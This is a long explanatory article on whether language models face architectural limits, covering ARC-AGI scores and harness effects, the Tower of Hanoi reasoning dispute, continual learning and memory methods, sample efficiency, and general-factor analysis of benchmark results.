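| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

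The last figure comes from OpenAI's own table, and ARC Prize verified both results from December 2025.

Size alone doesn't explain these gains. The foundation says that the newest models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. Small models can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. The researchers built knowledge of the test into it, for instance by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids. It scored only about 17% on version 2, so its skill didn't carry over well even to harder puzzles in the same format. The winner of the 2025 contest on version 2 scored 24% with 4 billion parameters,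 which is also small by current standards.

The amount of computation used to answer made a clear difference. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task, while Poetiq's system, which repeatedly refined its answers, cost $30. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3 did well by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. A solver can check each candidate rule against the example pairs before it answers, but most problems in the physical world don't allow this. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o3 to confirm that it worked this way, but puzzles that allow such checks do favour systems with plenty of computing power.

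Training on similar tasks probably helped too. Models receive the grids as arrays of numbers that stand for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's prompt to Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the test nor this code, yet the model's reasoning used the right colours. The foundation concludes that ARC data are well represented in the model, "either incidentally or intentionally". The public tasks have been online since 2019, so ordinary web data could account for this familiarity, which doesn't show that Google trained on the private tasks.

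A developer could prepare a model for the private tasks without seeing them. The model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, few private tasks will differ much from puzzles it has practised. If models mastered version 2 this way, they learned a family of puzzles thoroughly, which is a real skill but not the ability to handle novelty that Chollet wanted to measure.

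### Learning a game without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, has 135 games. On each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a key, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze-like space and work out how to deal with guards and moving patrols. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

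The designers also wanted to penalise blind trial and error. An earlier preview ranked systems by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes a method for the preview games, notes that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The final version scores each completed level as

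S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is a human baseline. A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, using twice the human number of actions, would score 1/15 × 1/4, or about 1.7%.

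The human score of 100% means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them solved every level. From the recorded games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

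The human baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The paper's April revision uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two accounts, perhaps because the new baseline is easier.

That 0.50% was the best score at launch. Alberto's July 2026 essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and on the 24th Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. The news site EconoTimes still reported this score for the model on the standard harness on 28 October, and no higher result appears to have come out by then.

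### One model, two harnesses

The foundation at first kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because they can contain human solutions. In an early trial, researchers built a harness for three of the public games and then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could evidently read the grids and operate the controls, but the strategy people had written for it helped only in games it suited.

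OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contained nothing about the games. Its engineers found that the official setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also discarded the oldest messages. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

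Chollet accepted the distinction in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test but called general settings fair if every customer can use them. He thought this might put companies on unequal terms, but found that acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves, while the Provider Adapter applies OpenAI's two settings.

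| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two figures come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose by 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. That gain came from the new model, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to size, data or reinforcement learning. The adapter added another 37 points to the best score without changing any weights.

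In the table, more reasoning usually improves scores on the standard harness, perhaps because the model has to work out much of its situation again on every turn. (It is unclear why no reasoning beats low effort.) With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters, and the adapter adds 61 points even when effort is set to none. If that setting leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must come from keeping a better record of the game.

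This makes the higher score easier to defend than it first appears. A person who plays one of these games remembers the last move and the reason for it, so the standard harness imposes a handicap that the human testers did not have. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should cope under the standard conditions, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. GPT-6 Astra is evidently much worse at deciding what to write down than at playing the games. But even if only the 62.7% counts, anyone who claims that the architecture can't learn unfamiliar games has to explain how it learned so many.

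### More efficient by one measure

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. It thought that even a system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. GPT-6 Astra's results refuted this expectation within six months. With the adapter at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

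However, the measure counts only moves in the game, not the thinking between them. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the rules, positions and planned steps of each game. In a separate test where it could run code in a sandbox, it wrote small programs for tu93: one to find routes, one for combat, one for the patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened. A program can simulate thousands of moves, none of which count as actions. The result shows that the model needs little experience of a new game, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but it may still need a lot of computation.

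The model was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### How general are the gains?

Training on similar games could also explain part of the rise on version 3, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, though one game is weak evidence of a decline. Ning says the results fit training on games of a particular kind, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

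In February 2026, according to a post quoted on Hacker News, Chollet expected models to master version 3 in "about one year" and said scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test directly. A model reached 99.9% less than six months after the launch. Targeting would explain the speed, but so would a broad improvement in reasoning, which ARC Prize credited for Opus 5's lead.

ARC Prize takes a position between these explanations. In an assessment of GPT-6 Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, it calls the model a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Chollet's public comments on the 2026 results have mostly been about fair testing and the effect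 of targeting, and they don't make clear whether he still considers language models a dead end.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Unlike ARC-AGI, which uses unfamiliar tasks, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used four well-known puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly (DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, for example), and a simulator checked every move.

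The best-known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks of different sizes has to go from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, a player must first move the n − 1 disks above it out of the way, and afterwards put them back on top. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1

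Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

On short puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size neither kind solved any. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Including the solution method in the prompt did not prevent the failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models delay the failure but run into the same fundamental limits.

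*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three objections. Long solutions need more tokens than a model can write. Some of the puzzles about ferrying pairs of people across a river have no solution, so no answer could have earned a point. And solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple routine, while a much shorter river crossing may require a search.

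The objection about length is right, and Apple's own results support it: Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the tower with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing of 11 moves. The objection about unsolvable items is also right, but it applies only to crossings with six or more pairs. The output limit explains less of the failure. At roughly ten tokens per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000, yet the models already failed at that size. The list of moves alone would have exceeded the limit only from 13 disks on.

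A small error rate can account for much of the remaining collapse. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 31 moves without a mistake in 97% of attempts and 1,023 moves in 36%. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed. A graph of success against size would show a sudden collapse even though the model was no worse at any single move. Such errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. The *Comment* interprets that change as some awareness of their own limits.

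Later experiments in 2025 support a mixed explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved instances with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled with around eight disks even when they could work in stages, so the output limit was not the only problem.

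Meyerson and colleagues then solved the tower with twenty disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For each move, they gave several calls to a language model the current position and the rule to follow, then took a vote on the answer. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. Since an ordinary model could compute each step, the result shows that the collapse came from a failure to carry out a long routine reliably. It is not evidence that a model can plan the solution unaided, because the harness had broken the problem down and supplied the method.

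These reruns used models from 2025. A 2026 model that can run code should find the Tower of Hanoi easy, since the solving program takes only a few lines and GPT-6 Astra wrote more complicated ones for ARC-AGI-3. Without running code, a model would need more than ten million tokens to solve twenty disks at ten tokens per move, which would not fit in a million-token context window. It would have to continue from a record of the current position, much as the proofs about written steps assume.

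### What a fallen benchmark shows

When a model passes a test, the result refutes the claim that models of its kind could not do the task, but what else it refutes depends on what critics had predicted. The prediction that larger models would not solve new grid puzzles without a reasoning stage has held up so far, but the broader prediction that no system built on a language model would solve them was wrong.

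Passing a test doesn't show that a system has the broader ability the test was meant to measure. Skills that go together in people may not go together in a machine, which may reach the same score by practising on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet made this point about ARC-AGI-1 before models had mastered its successors. In remarks that Willison (2025) collected, he called it the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence and said that failing meant a near-total inability to adapt, while passing meant only that a system had some ability.

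That asymmetry is reasonable for a very easy test. But if every failure counts against language models and every success counts for almost nothing, no result could change a sceptic's mind. When models succeed at tasks that critics chose because they expected failure, that should count as some evidence in the models' favour, especially if the success comes sooner than the critics predicted.

A new gap is also weak evidence of a lasting limit in the architecture. ARC Prize builds each version from tasks that people find easy and current AI systems find hard, and it calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". A new version will therefore show a large gap at first whether or not such a limit exists. How long the gap lasts under serious attempts to close it is better evidence. It lasted about five years for version 1, less than one year for version 2, and less than six months for version 3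 if the adapter counts.

A test's format can also hide a weakness. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the models received each frame as a text grid of symbols, so they never had to recognise a shape in an image. This is how GPT-6 Astra could master games that people play by sight and still do poorly on the Sixth Sense test a month later.

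## Learning and remembering after training

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game as it plays, but its weights stay frozen, so it keeps what it learned only as text saved by the harness. It lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. This lack is the strongest candidate for an architectural limit, because making a model larger does not unfreeze its weights.

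*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the podcaster's account of drafting essays with a model. The model's early suggestions are bad, so Patel rewrites the paragraphs and shows it the results. After about four paragraphs its suggestions become good, but by the end of the session it has lost its grasp of his style. Mowshowitz replies that the problem is a matter of skill in using the tools, and that Patel could get much more out of them with a better set-up.

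### Two places to store a lesson

When a user tells a model that one client wants its invoices in euros, the sentence enters the context window. When the model later writes an invoice for that client, attention can give the sentence a high weight, which makes a euro sign more probable. The model can use the information immediately, after a single example and without any parameter changes, but only while the sentence, or a note about it, is in the window.

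Storing the same lesson in the weights requires training. A developer would collect invoices with the right currency, let the model predict their text, and measure the error L. The training procedure then adjusts each parameter w by a small step that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the model uses euros for that client without a reminder, and the lesson takes up no space in the context window. However, the model uses the same parameters for many other tasks, so each step also affects how it does them.

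### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

A network with only two weights can show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero, the error depends only on w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for (1, 1) is 4 instead of 2.

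The network could have learned both examples, since weights of 3 and −1 give both correct answers. Training that alternates between the two examples would find those weights. Training on the new example alone would not, because that example contains no information about the old one. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Their small network learned to add 1 to other numbers, then lost the ability while it was being trained to add 2.

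Catastrophic forgetting can therefore affect any network, transformer or not, that learns things one after another and stores them in the same weights. Scale seems to help somewhat. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forget less than smaller ones. Developers can also mix old data into the new training, which is practical for a new release every few months but expensive after every conversation. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) run with frozen parameters because constant updates are costly and complex.

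### Do notes and long contexts count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage and anticipated the objection that it can keep notes. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. One example is putting a whole project into a long context window, which they say is inefficient and expensive, can overload the system's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

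Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no updatable store of its own experiences. Reynolds adds that if a model answers well with retrieval switched on but invents facts with it switched off, the good score measured the database, not the model.

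The reply is that what matters is the behaviour of the whole system. In *Memento-Skills*, an agent finds a stored skill that suits the task, acts on it, and then uses the outcome to revise the stored version. If M is the memory and s the situation, the probability that the system takes action a can be written as

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where μ is the probability of retrieving the stored item c and p is the frozen model. The model p never changes, but the system's behaviour π changes whenever M does. Text memories also have advantages over weights. A user can read, correct or delete them, and another model can use them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests that last possibility by giving models memory stores that other models built.

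The formula also shows the weakness of this approach, which is that everything the system has learned must reach the model through c, as text that fits into the window and that the model can act on. That works for an address or a formatting rule, less well for a feel for someone's prose, and hardly at all for a physical skill that nobody can put into words. Patel's complaint is about the second case. A style guide would help, but it might not capture everything the model picked up from four rewritten paragraphs.

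Whether long contexts fail after days or weeks depends on how fast the work fills them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At one token per word, a window of a million tokens would hold what they hear and read in about 60 eight-hour days. But an agent that reads code and program output at 10,000 tokens a minute would fill the same window in 100 minutes.

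### How well the substitutes work

Models have often been much worse at using long texts than short ones. In NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, the question shares almost no words with the sentence that answers it, so the model can't find the answer by matching words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models fell below half of their short-text scores.

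This weakness has shrunk quickly, at least for finding passages. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test in which the model must reproduce the answer to a particular request among eight similar ones hidden in about a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than five months earlier, scored 18.5%. Such rapid progress is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on long contexts, although Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it changed the architecture.

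*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from experience, which is harder than finding a passage. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems in the same setting, whose regularities the agent has to discover. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and some in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it needs fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so the agent also has to discard some of what it learned.

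A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compare each system with a copy that starts every problem afresh:

gain = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

If the copy averages 40 points out of 100 and the system with memory averages 55, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

The best result was close to that, a gain of 25.4% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history kept in its context. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, gained only 8.6% and was the most expensive, at $62.80 for a full run. A common failure was sticking to an early belief about the database even after feedback showed it was wrong.

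These results support part of the case against contortions, because condensing experience into notes lost useful information. They also show that a frozen model can learn from experience to some extent. The measure behind the 25% figure compares a system with itself, and its maximum score may be unreachable, so the figure doesn't mean that the agents learned a quarter as well as people. Keeping full histories worked best, but it eventually runs out of space. Better software might narrow the gap between notes and full histories, as OpenAI's harness did on ARC-AGI-3.

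### Adapters that learn during use

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory could take the form of an adapter that keeps adjusting the weights. The usual kind, a low-rank adapter or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W untouched and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, the adapter's matrices B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many, and training changes only those. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so the training cannot permanently damage it. But new training can still overwrite what the adapter learned earlier, and the adapter can impair the model's other abilities while it is attached.

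*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters with learning in context. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code library, organising files through an app, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, so the score shows only what it had carried over from earlier tasks.

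| What the agent carries from task to task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| An adapter that learns from a copy of the model with extra information | 27.1% |
| An adapter trained by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Earlier successful attempts, kept in context | 49.4% |
| Earlier successful attempts and a reinforcement-learning adapter | 51.6% |

Learning in context was better than either adapter alone. In the last laboratory task of one series, the agent had to measure a substance's temperature and put it in the right box. It succeeded in all 16 attempts with earlier attempts in its context, but in only 5 with the reinforcement-learning adapter. The other adapter made the agent worse at organising files, lowering its success rate from 57.7% to 44.8%.

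The two kinds of learning also affected behaviour differently. With earlier attempts in context, the agent spent less time looking up how things worked, but it also skipped checks that the current task required. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any trial queries. Adding the reinforcement-learning adapter restored many of these checks while the agent still avoided unnecessary lookups. This suggests that context is good for retaining facts about a setting and weights are good for retaining habits, though combining the two was only 2.2 points better than using context alone.

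Each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, which favours learning in context because much of the earlier experience can still fit in the context window. The advantage might shrink over thousands of tasks. In the database series, which was the longest, the adapter (33.1%) and the best context method (32.7%) scored about the same. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison on a different task in which weight updates beat learning in context. Their own experiment measures improvement within a single setting, so it doesn't show how much an adapter would harm the model's other abilities over months of use.

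### Training on the text being read

Test-time training, which helped systems solve ARC-AGI puzzles, can also store information from a long text as temporary changes to a model's weights. In a 2025 method by Tandon and colleagues, a transformer attends only to the most recent part of a text. It continues training on next-token prediction as it processes the text, so some of its weights retain information from earlier passages. A version with 3 billion parameters improved its predictions with longer contexts as much as an ordinary transformer did, and was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than the ordinary transformer at finding one exact detail in a long text, because the updated weights retain the gist better than the wording.

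Most test-time training methods discard their weight updates before the next task. Keeping the updates would turn test-time training into continual learning, but would also bring back catastrophic forgetting.

### Architectures with a learned memory

Google's Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues presented at the end of 2024, builds such updates into the design. Alongside attention, it has a small network M that serves as memory. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and M learns to return v when given k. Leaving out a momentum term, the update is

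M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} − θ_t ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

If M already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and the token doesn't change M. A surprising token produces a large gradient and changes M more. α_t makes old memories fade, and θ_t controls how quickly new ones form. The model learns to set both from the input during ordinary training. In tests of finding information in long texts, Titans models with fewer than a billion parameters handled more than 2 million tokens.

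Nested Learning, a 2025 paper from the same group, extends the idea by updating different blocks of weights at different intervals. In its demonstration model, Hope, fast blocks can absorb new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge, which should reduce forgetting. Versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion parameters did better than transformers of similar size on standard language tests. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the results don't show whether the advantage would hold at the size of a leading model, or whether such a memory would remain useful after a year of work.

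| Remedy | What changes during use | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | Text outside the model | Harness |
| Longer context windows | The amount of text in view | Mostly optimisation and more computing power |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights | Optimisation that continues after release |
| Test-time training | Some of the existing weights | Mostly optimisation |
| Titans and Hope | Memory weights with built-in update rules | New architecture |

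Adapters are a borderline case. An adapter that never stops learning is a small change of architecture if architecture includes which parts of a system change with experience. But developers can attach one to an existing transformer and train it with standard methods, so they don't need to replace the transformer.

The products that laboratories deployed in 2026 mostly relied on text for memory. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code automatically condenses long sessions into shorter text, and Codex keeps written notes. No leading laboratory appears to have released a general model whose weights keep learning from each user's sessions. Frozen weights limit current systems but are not an unavoidable feature of transformers, because developers can update a transformer at any time. Nobody has yet shown that they can do so continually, for months, at a reasonable cost and without damaging what the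 model already knows.

### How much data a skill takes

Even if forgetting were solved, a model that learned by updating its weights might need far more examples than a person, a separate problem known as sample efficiency. Patel estimates that people encounter about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion sees a million times as many.

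Larger models need less data to reach the same prediction error, so scale might close the gap. Patel argues that it can't, using the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget in the best way between parameters N and data D, the two penalties satisfy a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. With unlimited parameters, the model-size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow by the same amount without raising L. The amount of data required then falls by a factor of

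D / D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The factor is about 8.5 with the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published (a = 0.34 and b = 0.28). Patel rounds it to ten. Because that is far smaller than 50,000, he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The calculation is sound for models trained in the standard way, but it assumes the goal is to reach the same prediction error, which people don't reach themselves. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the independent writer Gwern points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. A system could therefore have human-level skills while predicting web text much worse than a leading model does. The formula can't be used to estimate how much data those skills would take.

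### How much people bring to a new task

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most comparisons of how much experience people and AI systems need to learn a task are unfair because people start with so much knowledge. It describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people normally finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders, keys and enemies, people took more than 20 minutes. A program that had never used those visual cues was largely unaffected.

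The post also cites programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2 exceeded the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play per game, but it did badly at some games that require long exploration before any reward. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, objects in the comments that if a program plays 100 real games and millions in simulation, the simulated games are relevant to a comparison with people.

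People's head start could come from evolution or from their own lives. Evolution is unlikely to have supplied much detailed knowledge, because the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, or 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, and only part of it affects the brain. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, another LessWrong post, argues from similar figures that people learn about 99.9% of what they know during their lives. Evolution may still have provided good learning rules and drives such as curiosity, which take far less space to encode than detailed knowledge.

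Sensory experience is the other possible source. Patel estimates that a childhood, including sight and sound, amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap considerably. But people born blind or deaf are generally as intelligent as others, so most of that input can't be essential to general intelligence. Gwern adds that the input is highly repetitive, as when someone sits in the same room all day.

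Patel's best argument compares how people and models learn after this head start. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, even though the model has already read much of the internet. The LessWrong post replies that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Both are right, because they describe different kinds of learning. People can learn many things quickly and remember them, whereas models learn quickly only from text in their context, which they don't retain, and learn durably only through slower changes to their weights.

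Learning to drive illustrates the disagreement. A teenager needs a few dozen hours of lessons after about 16 years of other experience. Byrnes says no existing general-purpose algorithm could take 18 years of varied experience, add 30 hours of driving and then drive as well as a person. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few additional known techniques, could drive that well after about two years of driving experience. Both predictions are untested.

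### Are slowly learned skills enough?

Some critics think this gap rules out general intelligence. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, so a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify. His main example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Bouchard says it needed 60,000 years of simulated play, compared with a deliberately generous estimate of 23 years for a professional player, a ratio of more than 2,500. The LessWrong post gives 13,300 years for AlphaStar, which would make the ratio about 580.

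Bouchard's more important point is that opponents adapt. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because the best humans played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while its weights stayed the same. Bouchard thinks people who have a skill can adjust it when circumstances change, and a program that can't do this has only part of the skill. More training data wouldn't fix this, because no dataset can cover changes that haven't happened yet.

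This argument is stronger against AlphaStar than against current language models, which can adjust within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Bouchard also wrote in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That claim no longer holds, because GPT-6 Astra has since contributed to the proof about prime numbers. A narrower objection remains, that models adapt quickly but don't retain and build on what they learn. A job that changes over several years requires both quick adaptation and learning that accumulates.

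Whether slow learning matters in practice depends on how often a task changes. Patel thinks models learn very inefficiently, but that the inefficiency can be affordable. A company trains a model once and can use the result in billions of sessions, so a skill that takes a thousand times more data than a person needs may still pay for itself. That works for common tasks, but not for a problem that only one workplace has and will be different next month.

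### Gwern's proposal: larger networks, trained differently

Gwern agrees that people generalise better than current models, but attributes the gap to how the models are trained rather than to the transformer architecture. Gwern proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high and then falls. This would combine scaling and optimisation, and Gwern thinks it might even work with simpler architectures.

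The idea builds on an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on an arithmetic problem, it may first memorise the examples, answering all of them correctly while failing on almost every new one. If training continues for much longer, the network sometimes starts to answer new ones correctly too, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Penalising large weights makes this more likely, since memorising many separate answers tends to require larger weights than a general method does.

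Gwern suspects that ordinary training leaves language models stuck at something like the memorising stage. They quickly learn shortcuts that work on most of their data, and the small steps of normal training don't take them far enough to reach a better solution. High learning rates would "catapult" the network out of the shortcuts, and a very large network would offer more routes to a general method. The human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion connections and learns from comparatively little data, might work in a similar way.

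This would also answer Patel's calculation, because the scaling law describes networks trained in the usual way and can't be used to predict what a very different training method would achieve. That doesn't show that such a method would work, however. The clearest examples of grokking come from small networks and simple problems. Gwern concedes that training a full-size language model until it groks in the same way would be impossibly expensive, so the proposal relies on high learning rates as a shortcut. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely" to be correct and suggests trying it first on arithmetic and the classification of small images.

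Gwern expects that, if it worked, the resulting model would perform poorly until late in training and remember few of the facts it had read. It might therefore reason more like a person but score lower on general knowledge than the models it replaced.

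## What benchmark scores across many models show

AI companies publish their models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Across many models, abilities rise together more strongly than they do in people. This pattern alone doesn't show balanced general intelligence, because scores can rise together while the gaps between them grow.

### How researchers extract a general factor

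Researchers start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. They convert each column to z-scores, so that all the tests have the same average and spread, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how well a single number summarises the table.

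If all K tests correlate with one another at r, the share is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five tests that correlate at 0.71 give a share of 77%, while five unrelated tests give 20% in a very large sample. Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, is closely related but is designed to exclude variation that affects only one test, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

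*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; journal version 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models from the online repository Hugging Face on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it, in line with CHC theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

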